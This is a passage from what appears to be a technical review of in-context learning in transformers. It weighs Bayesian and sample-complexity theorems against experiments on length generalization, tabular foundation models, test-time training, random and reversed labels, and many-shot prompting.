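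The required number of simulated datasets grows at least with the square of the complexity, which is the number of coefficients that describe a population. This gives a guarantee for all but a vanishing share of populations. A guarantee for one fixed population, the kind statisticians usually ask for, requires a number of datasets exponential in the complexity, because a model can do badly on a few populations without noticeably raising its average training loss. For 20 coefficients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the square is 400 and the exponential, e²⁰, is about 485 million.

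This theorem also concerns a series of models, each pretrained for samples of roughly the size it will be given. It contradicts the claim that learning from a prompt must be inefficient at high precision, but it doesn't guarantee that one frozen model stays efficient as its prompt grows without limit.

Architecture also matters. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) compares a transformer with linear attention to a selective state-space model, which reads the prompt in order and selects what to keep in a fixed-size memory based on each input. As the number of training tasks grew, the linear transformer's excess risk levelled off above zero, while the state-space model's fell to nearly zero. Neither model updates its weights at test time, so the linear transformer's remaining excess risk in this experiment comes from linear attention, not from in-context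 learning itself.

### Prompts longer than those in pretraining

The excess risk of Joo and Klabjan's transformer stops being level and rises sharply beyond about twice the training length, so additional examples can then hurt performance. This failure of length generalization, the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training, limits how many examples a model can use in practice.

One known cause is that softmax attention spreads out as the context grows. If one token's score is 4 higher than all the others, it gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of any other token. Among 50 other tokens it gets 52% of the attention, among 100 it gets 35%, and among 1,000 only 5%. A layer that learned to look up one matching example therefore mixes in more of the other tokens as the context gets longer. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) studies a partial remedy, which is to rescale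 the vectors after each attention and feed-forward block, as the original transformer did, instead of before it.

*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) identifies a related problem. The variance of attention outputs shrinks as sequences get longer, because each output averages over more items. If the items are independent and equally weighted, going from 50 to 200 of them halves the output's standard deviation. This averaging reduces noise in an estimate, but the later layers were trained on outputs at the scale that shorter prompts produce.

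In experiments on synthetic sequence tasks, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that test loss levels off as test sequences grow, and that longer training sequences lower the value at which it does so. Its theorem covers tasks that a certain idealized one-layer transformer can express. For any error ε, there is a finite training length such that a model that fits the task up to that length has error at most ε at every length. As in the linear layer, the error floor depends on training length and can be made arbitrarily small by training on longer sequences.

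### Tabular models against tuned methods

The largest test of whether transformers use examples well on real data comes from tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. The user gives the model a labelled dataset as its prompt, with one row per example, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The prompt can contain thousands of examples, far more than in Joo and Klabjan's experiment.

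According to its developers, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) outperforms tuned XGBoost and CatBoost, a similar tree-based program, and matches the accuracy of AutoGluon, which automatically combines many methods and was tuned for four hours. It accepts up to 50,000 rows, compared with 10,000 for its predecessor. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such models now often beat boosted trees on small and medium datasets.

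The margins can be small. These are test errors on one dataset, called "kick", from *Beyond IID* (2026):

| Method | Test error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.6, no tuning | 0.228 | 0.031 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 0.231 | 0.023 |
| TabICLv2, no tuning | 0.232 | 0.032 |
| TabDPT, no tuning | 0.248 | 0.035 |
| Random forest, no tuning | 0.256 | 0.018 |

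We can't infer much about the number of examples saved from differences of this size, because nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. If avoidable error falls as 1/k, CatBoost would need 25% more rows to match TabPFN-2.6 if 0.22 of the error on this dataset is unavoidable, but less than 2% more if only 0.10 is.

Tabular results therefore can't confirm or refute the ratio of 1.45. Tuned trees are a strong baseline but not the optimum, so a transformer could beat them and still use many more rows than a Bayes-optimal predictor would. The results do refute a stronger reading of Joo and Klabjan, that transformers fall behind ordinary methods once prompts reach about a hundred examples.

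Much of this success depends on pretraining that suits the length of the prompt. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares versions of the TabDPT model trained with contexts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. On a benchmark of 51 tasks, the version with the longest context and additional data preparation did best. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that the leading models were pretrained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows.

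### Can extra computation replace examples?

If the weights at test time are the problem, one could run the model for longer or update the weights. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests longer runs on linear regression, with a single linear attention layer and with GPT-2. When the models took more intermediate steps before answering, they could reach similar test errors with fewer examples. The prompts had the same length in training and testing, so the saving applies to both. But when the training data hardly varied in some of the directions that mattered at test time, more steps increased the error, and so did longer prompts.

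Test-time training updates the weights using labelled examples of the new task. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analyse it for one linear attention layer and noiseless linear regression with d inputs. The layer sees k examples in its prompt, and u further labelled examples serve for a single gradient step on its weights. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the pretrained layer's error is (d + 1)/(k + d + 1), and the best gradient step lowers it by about

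u/(u + d) · d³/(k + d)³.

Whether this saves examples depends on what one counts. With d = 100 and 200 labelled examples, the formulas give:

| Use of the labelled examples | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 in the prompt, the rest unused | 0.50 |
| 100 in the prompt, 100 for a weight update | 0.44 |
| All 200 in the prompt, layer pretrained at that length | 0.34 |

The update helps, but the same examples would have helped more in the prompt. Comparing the two formulas shows this holds for every k and u in this setting, where the pretraining tasks vary equally in all directions.

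Test-time training has an advantage when the new task doesn't resemble the pretraining tasks. In the extreme case, the task depends only on a direction in which the pretraining tasks never varied, and the pretrained layer makes no use of that direction however many examples the prompt contains. One gradient step from zero weights, with 100 examples in the prompt and 100 for the update, reduces the error to 0.53.

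Gozeten and colleagues also tested TabPFN v2 on real tables. After test-time training, the model with 200 examples in its prompt almost matched the untuned model with 1,000, which they describe as a fivefold reduction in the required sample size. But the training used 1,000 labelled examples, so the user needs as many labels as before. Only the prompt is shorter, and because the compute for attention grows with the square of prompt length, attention takes about 1/25 as much compute for each prediction.

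Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that fine-tuning language models required more labeled examples than in-context learning. On many datasets with large label sets, in-context accuracy was still rising with thousands of examples in the prompt.

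## Do the bounds describe large language models?

Applying one of the theorems to a language model requires knowing the quantities the theorem depends on, such as the prior probability of each task and how much evidence one example provides. Joo and Klabjan could calculate these for their small transformers because they generated the training data themselves, but nobody knows them for the web text on which language models train.

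| Quantity | Why it is hard to measure in a language model | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over tasks | Pretraining text carries no task labels | Priors fitted to curves of performance against k |
| KL divergence between tasks | It depends on each task's full distribution over text | Exact values in synthetic tasks |
| Dependence across delimiters | It is a worst case over all pairs of strings | None |
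| Excess risk over the Bayes-optimal predictor | Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction | Tests of properties that all Bayesian predictors share |

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the dependence constant c₁ for a language model. A sample of text could show that c₁ is too small for Wies and colleagues' theorem but not that it is large enough, because an untested pair of strings might still break the condition. Tong and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with instructions. Even the complete training corpus would show only whether a particular instruction occurs with a particular task, not whether that pairing had zero probability.

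Some properties of Bayesian prediction can be tested without knowing the prior. Suppose a model has seen ten labels from one source and gives the next label a 70% chance of being 1. The model then generates that label and adds it to the prompt. If a 1 raises the prediction to 73% and a 0 lowers it to 63%, the expected prediction is still 70%. Every Bayesian predictor has this martingale property when the order of the examples carries no information, whatever its prior.

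Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of the property in language models. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that these results falsify the Bayesian hypothesis, which is right for exact Bayesian inference. But a model that only approximates Bayesian inference would also violate the property to some extent, and Wakayama and Suzuki's bound allows for such a model through its Bayes gap.

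### Random labels

The best-known evidence that language models identify tasks more than they learn them comes from prompts with wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set.

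Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes lowered it more. Taking the example inputs from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups. Using random English words as label names lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

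Identification explains this pattern well, because the inputs and label names reveal a familiar task even when the labels are wrong. It also explains why four examples were enough to help and more than eight added little.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) suggests that the match between example inputs and test inputs matters less than this implies. Its experiment deleted every noun from the test inputs of several language-understanding benchmarks. Five examples with their nouns deleted did not help the OLMo 3 models more consistently than five intact ones. On the MNLI benchmark, the 32-billion-weight model retained 72% of its performance with either kind.

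In-context learning can depend on correct labels. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested a small transformer trained only for a synthetic classification task. Shuffling the labels cut its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing. That model had to get the rule from the prompt, whereas Min and colleagues' models had probably learned the rules for sentiment or paraphrase in pretraining.

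### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Consistently reversed labels give a model an alternative rule to follow, which random labels do not. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true ones, so a model's accuracy falls below 50% if it follows the reversal and is unchanged if it ignores it. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, for a total of 32 when there were two classes.

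When all the labels in the prompt's examples were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31%, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Smaller models in the other families barely changed their answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a label means emerges as models get larger.

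Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made the PaLM models worse at following reversed labels. But text-davinci-002 could follow them even though it was instruction-tuned.

These results count against identification in the form Wies and colleagues prove, where a long enough prompt with reversed labels must still produce the ordinary answer. An experiment can't refute a theorem, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for text-davinci-002. The most likely to fail is the separation condition, which excludes two tasks that share their inputs and differ only in a one-token label.

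A looser Bayesian account can add a reversed task to the mixture. Suppose that, for each input, the ordinary task gives one label a probability of 0.9 and the reversed task gives the opposite label a probability of 0.9. Each example from the reversed task then provides an average of 0.8 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats of evidence for that task. An ideal learner would switch after about 12 examples even if the reversed task had a prior of one in a billion. After 32 examples, it would have 56 nats of evidence, enough to overcome a prior of about 10⁻²⁴. The small models' failure to switch therefore suggests that they have no usable representation of the reversed task or don't weigh the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

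Newer small models do respond to reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight examples. With eight reversed examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47.4% on film-review sentences, down from 92.5% with correct labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot reverse a label's meaning, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and no answer can match both.

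The accuracy figures show a model partway towards reversal, but the prompts stopped at eight examples. The figures also fit the simple two-task calculation poorly. If the two tasks were equally likely after eight examples, the prior on the reversed task would be about one in a million, and a single example should have almost no effect. But one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks.

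Other evidence on small models is mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models were usually significantly worse at predicting reversed labels than ordinary ones, even when examples filled the context. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned tasks with swapped labels and improved with more examples. Larger models learn such labels more easily, but these results don't support a fixed size threshold.

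Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models scored near chance and the 540-billion-weight model scored well above it. This success need not mean that the model learned a new task, because a model that can already recognise implication only has to learn which word stands for it, which takes one bit of information. The paper's experiments on linear classification are better evidence of within-task learning. Large enough models could perform linear classification with arbitrary labels, and knowing that a task is linear classification does not reveal the classifier's weights.

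### How accuracy grows with more examples

Min and colleagues' finding that gains stop at about eight examples does not hold for tasks with many labels. Bertsch and colleagues used datasets with 6 to 151 categories. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets, with a largest gain of 50.8 points.

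Part of this gain may come simply from seeing more of the categories. Ten examples can show at most 10 of the 77 categories in the Banking-77 dataset. If all the categories were equally common, it would take about 380 random examples on average to see each one at least once, and about 850 for the dataset with 151 categories.

A longer prompt is also more likely to contain an example that closely resembles the query. Choosing examples by their word overlap with the query rather than at random improved accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500. Bertsch and colleagues then restricted attention so that each example could draw only on a few nearby blocks of examples and a fixed block at the start, while the query could still draw on every example. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its accuracy on Banking-77.

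They infer that the model mostly looks up relevant examples rather than combining all of them into one decision rule. This resembles the lookup that Li, Duan and Liang analyse, but is hard to reconcile with the uniform attention that Wakayama and Suzuki assume.

The order of the examples also matters more than the theorems imply. If the examples are independent, their order doesn't change a Bayesian predictor's answer. With 1,000 examples, the models came closer to this ideal, and random reordering changed less than half as many answers as it did with 10. But grouping 1,169 examples by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points on the dataset with 151 categories.

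Stronger models need fewer examples for the same kind of task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, levelled off early on that dataset, and some of their improvement came from no longer producing invalid labels. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples, improved Gemini 1.5's performance in both classification and text generation.

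On image tasks, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, k, on nine of ten datasets. At that rate, going from 10 to 100 examples helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If the model were only identifying which of a set of well-separated tasks it had been given, its performance would level off much sooner. GPT-4o also improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

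### A Bayesian formula for the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn the identification account into a formula that they can fit to a language model. In its simplest form, the model weighs the right task against everything else. The right task has prior ρ⁺ and gives each correct answer probability P⁺, and the alternative has prior ρ⁻ and gives it probability P⁻. After k examples, the predicted probability of the next correct answer is

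[ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(ak+1) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(ak+1)] / [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(ak) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(ak)].

The derivation treats all examples as identical. The efficiency a, also fitted, lets one example count as more or less than one Bayesian update. With ρ⁺ = 0.01, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2 and a = 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 with three and 0.75 with five. If a is 0.25, it takes 20 examples to reach 0.75.

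Arora and colleagues compared the formula with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. They trained small models on synthetic text like that of Xie and colleagues, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the models' curves and used it to predict the rest. They also fitted the formulas to the curves of seven language models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

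| Formula | Synthetic data, predicting the last 95% | Seven language models, fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian formula predicted best on synthetic data, and its fitted priors were roughly equal, which matches the five equally likely tasks in the training data. For the language models, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and there is no known prior to compare with the fitted one. Arora and colleagues therefore describe a Bayesian interpretation as compatible with language models' behaviour, but do not claim to have proved it.

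The good fit is weak evidence of identification, because the formula's adjustable prior, efficiency and pair of probabilities let it fit many rising curves, including ones that gradual learning within a task can produce.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a similar Bayesian model on reversed labels. It varied the number of reversed examples in a financial sentiment task and also pushed the language model's internal activations towards or away from reversal. The Bayesian model's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behaviour. The language model needed many more examples to reverse labels than to adopt a persona, which is consistent with a low prior for reversed labels.

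### Does the evidence per example set the pace?

The identification theorems predict, without requiring a fitted prior, that extra examples should help only if they distinguish the right task from the alternatives. Tong and colleagues' comparison of ambiguous and clear examples also included shorter prompts. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion weights.

| Task and model | Examples | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
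|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to sport, 30B | Ambiguous | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| | Clear | 18 | 41 | 56 |
| Country to sport, 235B | Ambiguous | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| | Clear | 42 | 54 | 60 |
| Company to person, 30B | Ambiguous | 74 | 78 | 82 |
| | Clear | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| Company to person, 235B | Ambiguous | 71 | 71 | 65 |
| | Clear | 94 | 93 | 85 |

The sports results are close to what the theory predicts, since clear examples helped more as their number grew and ambiguous ones helped little or not at all. The larger model's decline from 94% to 85% on the other task is unexpected, because more clear examples should make the right task more probable. Each figure comes from only about 165 prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. The researchers chose the clear and ambiguous pairs by judgement and did not measure the divergence between the rival rules.

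A small synthetic experiment controlled how informative the examples were, using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17 as the possible rules. An example with the inputs (0, 0) has the same answer under all three rules, so it gives no evidence about which one applies, while an informative example gives 5.4 nats on average. As the theory predicts, a two-layer transformer identified the rule faster when more of the examples were informative.

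But the transformer needed many more examples than an ideal Bayesian learner. When a quarter of the examples were informative, the transformer's error was 0.45 after 8 examples and 0.05 after 64. The ideal learner's error was already 0.08 after 8, and it would reach 0.05 after about ten. KL divergence predicted which prompts would need fewer examples, but not how many the trained model needed.

### Tasks outside the pretraining mixture

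The same paper tests small transformers on a task missing from their pretraining. The models learned three operations modulo 17: add 1, double, and subtract 3. The target task was to perform all three in order, which turns x into 2x − 1. When the models had to give the final answer directly, their error was about 0.96 whether the prompt contained 1 example or 64, compared with 0.94 for random guessing.

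When the models instead carried out the three familiar steps one at a time, their error fell from 0.46 with one example to 0.008 with 64. When they followed another three-step plan for the same target that used two unfamiliar operations, their error stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The improvement therefore depended on the steps being familiar, not just on writing out intermediate results.

This strongly supports the mixture assumption, but in a case chosen to favour it. A model trained on only three tasks can do well in pretraining by memorizing them. Raventós and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, handled unseen linear functions once pretraining contained enough tasks. Language models are trained on vastly more than three tasks, so their behaviour on a new one could be closer to that of these transformers.

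It is hard to find a task that is certain to be absent from a language model's training data. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tried to reduce the role of prior knowledge by using synthetic strings, mazes and graphs, often written in arbitrary symbols. The study gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model could score at most 95% by learning a task.

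Average accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than few-shot prompts contain. The best averages across models were 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 80% for parity, but only 61% for recognising a reversed string. With many examples, replacing the task description with random words made little difference. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which an instruction shifts the odds once, while each example adds more evidence.

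De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. Two of his arguments against its robustness are weaker than they look. Decision trees and other standard methods beat the models' average on about half the tasks, but they were trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts contained at most 100. The models also did worse when test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples. His definition of PAC learning counts this as a failure, but Valiant's assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

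The study's stronger evidence against robust learning is the large difference between related tasks. A simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can both recognise a pattern and check a path through a maze, yet the best average accuracies on the two tasks differed by 31 points. Neither task is clearly inside or outside the pretraining mixture, because the answer depends on what counts as a task. A particular maze rule in a particular alphabet is probably new, but a general type of task, such as checking a path, probably isn't. The mixture assumption can therefore fit almost any result unless researchers specify the task types in advance.

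De Wynter's accuracy figures are out of date, because the four models he tested are from 2024 or earlier and much stronger ones are now available. He also excluded reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. He expects them to do better on such tasks, and the experiment with familiar steps suggests the same.

### Predictions and later explanations

The theory explained several of these findings only after they were published. Min and colleagues published the random-label results a year before Wies and colleagues proved that their model would behave the same way and cited the agreement. Wies and colleagues' bound could not have predicted how few examples are needed, because at 95% confidence it never covers fewer than 48, and Min and colleagues saw gains with four. Adding a reversed task to the mixture also accounts for Wei and colleagues' results, but the theory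 did not predict them.

Other results were closer to real predictions. Arora and colleagues used their formula to forecast most of a curve from its beginning, though only for small models trained on synthetic data. The Bayesian account also implies that ambiguous examples should help less than clear ones, and that a consistent but wrong instruction should lose its influence as examples accumulate. Tong and colleagues observed both effects in a model with 235 billion weights. However, these predictions concern only the direction of each effect, and other accounts could make them too. None of the theorems has correctly predicted, in advance, how many examples a language model would need for a given accuracy.

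Simplified models are useful because they allow experiments that language models don't. Researchers can remove a task from pretraining, fix the evidence per example at a known value, or compare predictions with the exact optimum. When a language model then responds to the same change in the same direction, as the Qwen models did, the simple model provides a plausible explanation of its behavior.

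The argument against the bounds is that they leave out factors that substantially change the number of examples needed. In most of the theorems, labels are arbitrary symbols and the order of examples does not matter. In language models, the ordinary meaning of a label can outweigh 32 contrary examples, and grouping the same examples by label can lower accuracy by 25 points. An estimate of k from a simplified model could therefore be wrong by a large factor. It could be too high if the language model has already learned the task, or too low if its earlier training conflicts with the rule that the examples show.
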